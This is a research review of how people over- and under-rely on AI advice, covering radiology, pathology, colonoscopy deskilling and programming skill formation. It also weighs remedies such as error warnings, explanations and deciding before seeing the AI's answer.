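A radiologist checking for a condition that affects 10% of patients might see a faint shadow on an X-ray, put the probability at 50%, and then learn that the AI puts it at 30%. Since 30% is three times the usual rate, the AI's prediction looks like further evidence for the condition. A radiologist who treats it that way would raise the estimate to 79% if the prediction gets full weight, or to 59% at the weight of 0.26.

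But the AI's prediction was also based on the shadow. Suppose that, among patients with such a shadow, the AI gives a prediction near 30% to two in ten of those who have the condition and three in ten of those who don't. For these patients, the prediction is weak evidence against the condition, so the radiologist should have lowered their estimate to 40% instead of raising it.

The real radiologists made this kind of error. When the AI predicted a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, although the best use of both sources would have lowered them. According to the model, ignoring the overlap pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

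Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, the best system would usually let either the AI or the radiologist decide alone. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, radiologists would handle about half of the cases for one common finding, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers calculate this for one finding at a time and assume that radiologists keep making the same mistakes. The radiologists had seen 50 example predictions before they began but did not have months of experience with the tool, and longer practice or better training might change the result.

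#### Why people give AI too little weight

Algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in 2015, is a possible but not an obvious explanation for the radiologists' behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues say their finding echoes it. About 60% of the radiologists had used AI tools for radiology before, so some may have learned from earlier mistakes to be cautious. But in a survey at the end of the experiment, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

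People can also underuse good advice because they overrate their own judgement. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this with online participants who classified statements as true or false, with money at stake. GPT-4o gave them a probability that each statement was true. When that probability was close to 0 or 100%, participants were less accurate than if they had followed it.

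The researchers then compared participants' final answers with the best possible use of the evidence. Participants gave about the right weight to the AI's assessment but far too much to their own impressions. In that situation, people would have to learn how often they themselves are wrong, and convincing them that the AI is accurate would not fix the problem.

The same participants put less effort into their own checking when the AI was confident, but still gave their own findings too much weight relative to the AI's. The reduced effort had only a small effect on the quality of their judgement. These were untrained people doing an unfamiliar task, so the experiment is better evidence that the two faults can occur together than of how often professionals have them.

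Better models reduce what human judgement can add. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used the same data to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send a substantial share of statements to people, but would be barely more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

### How one habit leads to both errors

The radiologists' estimated weights show how someone can underweight AI in general and still accept its mistakes. Suppose one radiologist thinks a finding is 60% likely and a colleague thinks it is 80% likely. Both then see an AI prediction that is nine times more probable if the finding is absent, and neither has reason to think the AI's evidence overlaps with their own. With a weight of 0.88 on their own assessment and 0.26 on the AI prediction, the first drops to 45% and now thinks the finding is probably absent, while the colleague drops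 to 66% and still thinks it is probably present.

The colleague has rejected good advice if the AI is right, and the radiologist who started at 60% has accepted bad advice if it is wrong. Both gave the AI's advice about a quarter of the weight they should have, and at full weight both would have dropped below 50%.

Researchers who plant a wrong prediction would record the switch to 45% as over-reliance, but those who estimate weights across many cases would say that both radiologists rely on the AI too little. Planting errors shows how much damage bad advice does to people who cannot tell it is bad. Researchers estimate weights to learn whether people would do better across all cases if they followed the AI more or less.

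This also means that the results with planted errors alone don't justify telling doctors to trust AI less, because doctors who discount all advice also lose correct diagnoses.

The form of the advice probably matters as well. The doctors in Qazi's study saw complete recommendations from an LLM, and the radiologists in Dratsch's saw a specific rating, so both groups could adopt the advice as given. The radiologists in Agarwal's study saw probabilities, which they had to turn into a judgement themselves. None of these experiments gave the same professionals the same advice in both forms, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the form.

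### Following advice that fits a stereotype

People may also rely too much on AI for some cases and too little for others. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments on algorithmic advice in public services, each with between 605 and 1,345 participants. Participants overrode the advice when other evidence contradicted it, which suggests they did not simply defer to machines. But they were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence.

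An average acceptance rate can hide such a pattern. Imagine a benefits officer who accepts 80% of an algorithm's fraud warnings about one ethnic group and 40% of its equally reliable warnings about another. If there are as many warnings about one group as the other, the officer accepts 60% overall, and that figure doesn't show that the first group gets much less protection from the algorithm's mistakes. A human reviewer meant to correct a biased system may add to the bias instead.

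The evidence does not show that selective adherence is general among officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find it in their experiment with Dutch civil servants. They ran the experiment soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which involved an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem.

### Doctors with real patients

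Most of the evidence on doctors comes from written or simulated cases. However, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in a trial at two hospitals in western China, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists from 24 medical fields. Before seeing the specialist, about two-thirds of the patients talked for three or four minutes with PreA, a chatbot that took their medical history and wrote a report with suggested diagnoses and tests. The specialist read the report just before the consultation. For the remaining patients, the report contained only age and sex.

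Consultations averaged 4.41 minutes without the chatbot PreA and 3.14 minutes when patients had used it on their own. If doctors had been copying PreA's conclusions, their clinical notes on these patients should have looked different from notes on other patients. Tao and colleagues could tell the two kinds of note apart only slightly better than chance, and they found no significant difference in the notes on history, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

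It is good evidence that doctors did not copy PreA's reports wholesale, but it cannot rule out over-reliance. The researchers planted no errors and did not report how doctors responded to reports that were wrong. If PreA usually suggested what a doctor would have concluded anyway, notes from a doctor who accepted every suggestion would look much like notes from one who checked them all. PreA and the doctors did usually agree, matching at least 92% of the time wherever a doctor had written something that the researchers could compare with the report. Accepting one serious mistake in every 100 patients would hardly change the overall pattern of a doctor's notes.

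The doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report. That may be enough for a short summary when the patient is about to walk in and can correct it. The doctors in Qazi's study worked from a written case and had nobody to question, so they had fewer chances to find out that the advice was wrong.

### What training, setting and experience change

Planted errors could still mislead Qazi's doctors after the 20-hour course, but the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a further safeguard in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

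Training might still help doctors get more from a good system. The AI-trained doctors in the earlier Pakistani trial gained 27.5 points from an LLM after adjustment, while Goh's doctors gained almost nothing. But Goh's doctors scored 74% without AI, compared with 42.6% for the Pakistani doctors, so they had less room to improve. Neither trial compared trained doctors with untrained ones.

Doctors seem to defer more to an LLM if they see its recommendation before forming their own judgement, according to research described in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis can compare the recommendation with it.

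The kind of task may matter even more. The strongest positive results that Sánchez reviews are for finding specific things in images. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in a breast-screening programme, radiologists using AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readers. Their screen-reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers. The researchers measured the performance of a whole planned procedure that included AI support, which is different from giving doctors an LLM and leaving each of them to decide when to believe it.

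Experience protected most clearly against wrong AI advice in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation at Ankara University by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026). Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either about right or badly wrong. The table compares their recommended next steps with results from the other experiments on wrong advice.

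| Who took part | Accuracy without AI | With sound advice | With wrong or biased advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani doctors with AI training | not measured | 84.9% | 73.3% (errors in half of the cases) |
| Clinicians in 13 US states | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | not measured | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | not measured | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage residents in Ankara | not measured | 77.3% | 45.3% |
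| Advanced residents in Ankara | not measured | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents, who had all completed a period of work in breast imaging. They also recognised the wrong estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence was 5 in right estimates and 1 in wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for early-stage residents. In cancer cases, early-stage residents recommended the right next step 92% of the time when the estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong.

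Yet the accuracy of Dratsch's very experienced radiologists fell by 37 points. A likely reason for the difference is that the Ankara residents read descriptions of the images, so someone who knew the rules could work out the correct answer and see that the AI's estimate did not match it. Even experts are less certain when reading a mammogram. The Ankara study also had only ten residents at each level, and two of its own radiologists decided which answers were correct.

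Appropriate reliance requires resisting wrong advice and accepting correct advice, and experience may not help as much with the second. The confidence that leads an expert to dismiss wrong suggestions may also lead them to dismiss correct ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data by Yu and colleagues (2024), in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI. They also cite Martin (2026), who found larger gains among people who judged their own accuracy more realistically. This fits the fact-checking experiment, in which people's main mistake was overrating themselves.

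The protection experience does give may also fade. Sánchez reviews a study in which endoscopists found fewer growths when working without AI after they had used it routinely.

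## Why do people stop checking, and does long use make it worse?

People stop checking AI output partly because checking takes effort, other work competes for their attention, and they find mistakes so rarely that they have little reason to expect one. Long use could make this worse by making people less willing to check or by weakening the skills they need to spot a mistake. In short experiments, people learn less when AI does the work for them, but two studies of doctors who used AI for months reached different results.

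### When a check is worth making

Suppose an accounts clerk uses AI to enter invoices and can check each entry before the payment goes out. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the clerk's estimate of the chance that the entry is wrong, d is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the cost of checking. If p is 2%, d is 0.8, L is $500 and c is $5, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8, which is more than the $5 it costs. If p fell below 1.25% and the other figures stayed the same, checking would cost more than it saved.

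Suppose the clerk bears only half of the loss. The average check is then worth $4 to the clerk but still costs $5, so the clerk skips it. The firm still loses $500 per error. Over 1,000 invoices, skipping the checks saves $5,000 of work but allows $8,000 of losses they would have prevented.

Shared responsibility can also lead two people to rely on each other. If the clerk expects a manager to catch 80% of the errors, the clerk's check matters only for the other 20%, and its value falls from $8 to $1.60. The manager can reason the same way about the clerk. Both then skip a check that either would have made alone.

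There is less evidence on how often this happens with AI. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that officials can rationally accept a system's output when they are short of time, have productivity targets and see their superiors endorse its use. He draws on his own experiments on judgement but does not report how often officials behave this way.

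A clerk who skips checks for these reasons may have judged the odds correctly, in which case the problem is how the firm divides the losses. It would be automation bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, if the clerk approved the AI's figure when the supplier's invoice, which was open on the same screen and could be checked with almost no effort, showed a different one.

Researchers can help separate calculation from bias by making checking easier or errors more serious, since people who calculate should then check more. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies by Romeo and Conti (2025), cites earlier research by Lyell and Coiera in which people were more likely to trust a system too much when its output was harder to verify. This is consistent with calculation, but most of Shaw and Nave's participants still followed wrong answers to short puzzles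 when they had money at stake and got feedback, so effort is probably not the whole explanation.

People may also misjudge how much effort they are spending. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 developers studied code with and without AI while also doing a reaction-time task, where slower responses indicate a heavier mental load. Reaction times were 11.2% longer with AI and stayed longer in a later test without it, but the developers rated the work about equally difficult. The researchers attribute the extra load partly to how the developers checked the AI's answers.

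### Attention on other work

People can also fail to check without considering whether checking is worth the effort. When they have several things to do, they shift their attention from the automated task to the ones that need a person. A pharmacist who is answering the phone while software screens prescriptions may never wonder whether a result needs a second look. Romeo and Conti report that Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) traced complacency and automation bias to shared mechanisms of attention and decision-making.

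According to Romeo and Conti, people over-rely on automation even when they have only one task, and mental load predicts over-reliance better than multitasking does. Someone reading a 60-page contract drafted by an LLM has only one task, but may have little attention left by page 40.

A survey of developers, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), suggests that their attention is more divided when they work with AI. Respondents said that when they used AI, they switched tasks more often and were less often in deep focus. They also stepped through code with a debugger less often, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. However, they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. These are respondents' impressions of their own work, and the survey cannot show that divided attention caused the other changes.

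### Why people underestimate the error rate

The clerk's calculation depends on p, which is hard to learn from experience when errors are rare. A system that is wrong 2% of the time has a 55% chance of getting 30 answers in a row right, so after a month of daily use, many people will have no way to tell it from a system that is never wrong. If it were wrong 10% of the time, the chance of such a run would be 4%.

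Romeo and Conti describe a paradox in which a more accurate system earns more trust, and people then examine its output less critically. This does not always leave more errors in the finished work. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches half of the errors, 5% of the outputs remain wrong. If a better system is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer stops checking, only 2% remain wrong. Not checking becomes more dangerous if people give the system harder work and its error rate rises, or if a single error could do serious harm.

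Errors that nobody catches also make a system look better than it is. Suppose the clerk checks one in five of 1,000 entries, of which 20 are wrong. The 200 checked entries will contain about four errors, and the clerk will find about three of them. If nobody reports the other 17, the clerk has seen three errors in 1,000 entries and may put the error rate at 0.3%. At that rate, the average check is worth only $1.20, so the clerk has a reason to check less. Dividing by the 200 entries checked would have given 1.5%, which is close to the true 2% and high enough to justify checking.

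Outside feedback can break this cycle. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, it made people much less likely to follow an adviser who was consistently wrong. But people in many jobs get little feedback. A doctor who misses a growth, for example, may not find out for years, if ever.

Fluent and confident wording can also lower p. A person who gives a detailed, orderly answer often knows the subject, but an LLM can write a false answer as smoothly as a true one. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues' AI adviser was more persuasive in conversation than in one-line messages. Explanations may have a similar effect. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust when they are too technical, too demanding or too simple, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

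### Time pressure

Earlier experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people depend more on automation. Rice and colleagues (2008) found more dependence, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found less. One would expect people to rely more on AI when they are in a hurry, because each check takes up a larger share of the time they have.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, studied 28 pathology experts. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories use such estimates to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. Participants first worked alone. Two weeks later, they saw the same images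 with estimates from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of them. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, participants whose unaided estimate was on the correct side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, participants followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one. Harmful changes at the threshold outnumbered helpful ones, even though the AI brought participants' estimates closer to the true percentages on average.

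The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it does not measure how often people accept wrong advice. The AI also may not have caused all 38 errors. A pathologist might estimate 27% for an image one day and 23% for the same image two weeks later, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI to measure this variation.

Participants made 19 of these harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but Rosbach and colleagues had too few cases to test whether that difference was more than chance.

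The full set of estimates gives clearer evidence. The researchers measured how far participants moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. At those averages, someone whose own estimate was 20% and who saw an AI estimate of 60% would answer about 40% without the countdown and 42% with it.

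*Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 analysis of the same experiment by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the participant's own first estimate. The AI's influence was greater with the countdown and smaller among more experienced participants. Moving about halfway towards advice is sensible if the adviser is independent and about as accurate as the person being advised. The countdown may therefore have made people rely more on AI without making their decisions much worse. Pathologists at work also face a different kind of pressure, from the number of samples waiting rather than a clock on each one.

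*Offloading Score*, a study by Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), gave 40 experienced freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded the steps each developer took and estimated how many more they would have needed without AI. If a job would take ten steps alone and takes six with AI, the developer has offloaded 40% of it. Developers offloaded an average of 45% when given one hour and 31% when given four. Those with less time also reused more of the AI's output directly and had fewer exchanges with it.

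The result is weaker evidence about time pressure than it looks, because Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that a short deadline makes people rely more on AI and used the deadline to test whether their new measure could detect this. Two simpler measures, the share of AI-written code that developers kept and their own ratings of mental load, did not differ significantly between the groups. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit also had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong answers. Time pressure probably makes people rely on AI somewhat more, but these experiments do not show that it makes them accept many more errors.

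### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Long use could weaken people's skill at checking. This would reduce d, the chance that a check finds an error, and give them less reason to check. In the invoice example, if the clerk's chance of spotting an error falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the average check is worth $4 instead of $8 and no longer justifies its $5 cost.

The best-known evidence of deskilling with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using such a system routinely. It compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after.

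Sánchez reports that across 1,443 of these procedures by 19 endoscopists, the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to an interview with the researchers in The Hospitalist.

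The study was observational, with no random assignment of doctors or patients. Sánchez points out that the drop could also reflect the season, a longer trend or a change in the mix of patients. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues still found the link with AI after adjusting for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways.

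The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Deskilling could explain this, but so could chance, because a centre that has had three unusually good months tends to fall back towards its average. They concluded only that exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), found no such drop. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

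| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors had a higher detection rate while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was still above the starting level, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for patients and other factors, so the trial shows neither lasting learning nor lost skill. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes the rate for that phase less reliable.

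The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss among the experienced doctors, who are the closest match to those in Poland. The confidence interval around their small decline includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much and may have had less to lose when it was removed.

The timing also differed, because the Polish doctors' later procedures took place while their centres routinely used AI, and the Norwegian doctors' last phase came after AI was removed. A doctor who is used to a system that marks growths might look less carefully on the occasional day without it, but return to old habits once it is permanently removed. If so, the Polish doctors may have changed how they searched without losing the ability to search well. Neither study tested this explanation.

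One way to find out would be to keep testing people without AI. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose withholding AI at intervals and measuring how fast a person's unaided score changes between tests. They have tried their measures only in a computer simulation. In a study of doctors, a comparison group that never used AI would also help separate deskilling from seasonal changes.

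### Learning a skill with AI

AI may stop beginners from acquiring a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library, Trio, with or without an AI assistant. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the programmers as mostly junior, though more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

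Those who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%). They did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone who used AI completed the second task in time, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs to find mistakes in AI-written code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this practice is why that group learned more.

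Results also varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
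| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The table suggests that people can use AI and still learn, but the participants chose how to use it themselves. The four who kept asking the assistant to fix their code may have done so because they were already struggling. Each group also had only two to seven people, so one or two unusual participants could change its average considerably.

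Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to reduce learning further, because people who use agents write fewer questions and do less of the work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people understand code that an agent has written for them. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. Others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

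The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but then did much worse on questions about their own code, such as what a particular part was for. In a second task, everyone had to add features using only the chatbot. The students who had used the agent did slightly better on average, but they had started with more complete code. After the researchers adjusted for this, those students did worse than the others.

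Both experiments tested people immediately after a single session. They show that AI can reduce how much someone learns from a task, but they don't show what happens to a programmer over a year, when slow learners might catch up or small gaps might accumulate. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), even reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but it was a retrospective study of only six endoscopists.

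AI companies' usage data would not answer this question either. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that such data show which tasks people do with AI, but not whether they become better at doing them alone. If a junior lawyer drafts 200 contracts with AI in a year, the data would show the 200 contracts but not whether she could now draft one unaided. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to separate tests of what they can do alone.

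### From approving every step to stepping in

People's checking habits can change even if their skills do not. Spatola says that in his research, reliance grew more over time with systems that gave direct answers than with systems that helped people think a problem through. When the system later gave wrong guidance, the people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. His article gives no figures, so the size of the effect and the time it took to develop are unclear.

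One visible sign that people rely on AI agents is how often they approve actions without looking at them. A coding agent may ask for permission each time it edits a file or runs a command, and many agents let the user turn these requests off. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand their code less, as did those who copied and pasted their prompts. This is a correlation, and caring less about the task might explain both the habits and the poorer understanding.

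Approving less often also has a benign explanation. A new user has to find out what the agent does well, while an experienced one may know which steps need attention. If so, watching the overall direction of the work and stepping in when something looks wrong could be better supervision than clicking "approve" 50 times. It may also be the only practical way to supervise an agent that produces more code than anyone can read line by line.

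The checking threshold helps show when this makes sense. If the agent has a 2% chance of choosing the wrong file to read, and the mistake would waste $1 worth of time, a check that catches 80% of such mistakes saves less than two cents on average. If the agent has the same chance of deleting the wrong database, at a loss of $50,000, the check saves $800. An experienced user could reasonably let the agent read files freely but still insist on approving every deletion, which they couldn't do if they turned off all approval requests.

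To step in, the user must also notice the problem while there is still time to act. Someone can undo a bad edit an hour later but can't unsend an email to a customer. The user must also understand the work well enough to see that something is wrong, and good results do not guarantee that understanding. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, novices with the agent produced code as accurate as more skilled students' code but understood it less well.

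More frequent interruptions by experienced users would be only weak evidence that they supervise well. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad one, but once they turn approvals off, they have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Interruptions could rise for that reason alone, even if users catch fewer of the agent's mistakes. To find out how well users supervise, researchers would have to identify the agent's wrong actions and count the ones users stopped before any damage occurred.

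## What helps people reject bad advice and still use good advice?

A remedy for over-reliance should make people accept fewer wrong AI answers without making them reject so many right ones that their decisions get worse. It should also preserve most of the AI's time savings. Reducing acceptance of wrong answers alone is easy, because people who ignore the AI accept none of them.

Suppose an AI system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who rejects its answer and decides alone is wrong 30% of the time. The table gives invented counts before and after the reviewer reads a warning about AI errors.

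| | AI right (900 cases) | AI wrong (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 870 before, 750 after | 80 before, 50 after |
| Reviewer rejects | 30 before, 150 after | 20 before, 50 after |

The warning reduces over-reliance from 80 cases to 50. But the reviewer now decides 200 cases alone instead of 50 and gets 60 of them wrong instead of 15. Total errors rise from 95 to 110, and the 150 extra decisions take time.

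This warning increases total errors, even though it lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 30 percentage points and of right answers by only 13, because right answers are nine times as common. Each additional wrong answer the reviewer rejects prevents 0.7 errors on average, while each additional right answer rejected causes 0.3. At these rates, the warning reduces total errors only if the AI is wrong in more than 16% of cases. In an experiment that planted wrong answers in half of the cases, the same warning would prevent a net 85 errors per 1,000 cases.

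Researchers can measure the effect of advice more precisely if they know what each person thought before seeing it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, count how often people abandon a correct judgement after a wrong recommendation, and how often they correct a mistake after a right one. This excludes cases where the person would have agreed with the AI anyway.

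In Shaw and Nave's study, money combined with feedback helped people both when the AI's answers were right and when they were wrong. Many workplaces can't provide prompt feedback, so researchers have looked for remedies that work without it.

### Warnings and stated error rates

The easiest remedy is to tell users, in one sentence, that the AI makes mistakes. Most major chatbots already display such a warning, and under the EU's AI Act, people who use AI in high-stakes decisions should understand how reliable it is.

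In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants played clinicians who examined pictures of tissue for an invented disease. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was in the majority. A label above each picture gave the AI's diagnosis, which was right for 50 of the 60 pictures. All ten errors were on pictures in which a particular colour made up 60% of the cells. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI.

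In Experiment 1, which had 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. In Experiment 2, 198 people recruited online read that AI can help to reduce human error, and about half of them also read that it is not infallible and can be biased. The table shows how often each group misclassified pictures with a 60–40 split. Figures for Experiment 2 are averages of two subgroups.

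| What participants read | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right | Errors on the first kind of picture after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |

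The general warning cut errors on the misleading pictures by almost half, and people who read it were also less likely to repeat the AI's mistake later. In Experiment 1, the students who read "20% wrong" made the fewest errors, but the difference from those who read "80% correct" was not statistically significant. The abstract's claim that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy therefore goes beyond the evidence.

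The messages do not seem to have worked by improving people's estimates of the error rate. At the end of Experiment 1, students who had read nothing about accuracy estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. This was closer to the true 17% than the other groups' estimates of 27% and 35%, yet these students had followed the AI's wrong labels most often. People can know roughly how often a system is wrong and still not check its answer in a particular case.

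The warnings did not noticeably increase errors when the AI was right, but this task could hardly have revealed such an increase. Anyone could compare the colours, and participants had to show in a practice round that they could, so rejecting a correct label did them little harm. In Experiment 3, the warning gave some protection, but people with the AI still made more errors than people without it.

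A warning is riskier when the AI is more accurate than the person. Vicente and Matute cite experiments by Kim and Song (2020, 2023) in which people accepted fewer of an AI's recommendations after reading either its accuracy or its error rate. If people who are less accurate than the AI can't tell which recommendations to reject, they may lose more by rejecting good advice than they gain by rejecting bad advice. Jones and colleagues' participants had also read that their adviser might be wrong, but most of those who were unsure of their own answer still followed its advice.

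### Explanations

An explanation could help people check an answer, but it could also simply give them a reason to believe it. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, but did not improve the results of people and AI working together. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with research by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which making it more worthwhile to check answers reduced over-reliance.

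The accounts clerk's calculation helps explain the difference. Checking an amount costs $5 and saves $8 on average. An explanation that points to the line on the invoice where the AI found the amount might cut the cost of checking to $1. An explanation that the amount is "consistent with this supplier's previous invoices" leaves the cost at $5. If it also halves the clerk's estimate of the chance of error, checking seems to save only $4, so the clerk skips it.

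Many explanations are of this reassuring kind, which may be why explanations have helped little on average. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The clinicians in Jabbour's study also gained little from explanations when the model was biased.

Matschak and colleagues found evidence that explanations have opposing effects on whether people follow bad advice. They asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. These explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer switches from a correct judgement to a wrong recommendation. But people who found the system more transparent also trusted its competence more and assigned it more responsibility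 for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with more such switches. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people switched from a wrong judgement to a correct recommendation.

This suggests that designers should consider who seems responsible for a decision, as well as how clear an explanation is. The evidence is indirect, because Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned who saw explanations but could not randomly assign trust or a sense of responsibility. People who already trusted the system may have been more likely both to call it transparent and to follow it.

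### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing designs require people to think before they can accept an AI's answer, often by making them record their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but users liked it less than simpler designs.

Recording a person's own answer shows where they disagree with the AI. If a doctor working alone is right in 80% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, an AI is right in 90%, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 260 cases, including 80 of the AI's 100 errors. The doctor can then concentrate on those 260 cases and check the other 740 more lightly, since both are wrong in only 20 of them.

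Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's means the doctor has to judge all 1,000 cases unaided, which may use up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. The doctor is also wrong in 180 of the 260 disagreements, so a doctor who usually sticks to the recorded answer will reject much good advice. The fact-checkers in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's experiment already gave their own judgement too much weight, and writing it down first could strengthen that tendency.

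Answering before consulting a persuasive AI also offers limited protection. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, all participants gave an answer before talking to the AI adviser, and many still abandoned correct answers. No group saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell from these experiments how much deciding first helped.

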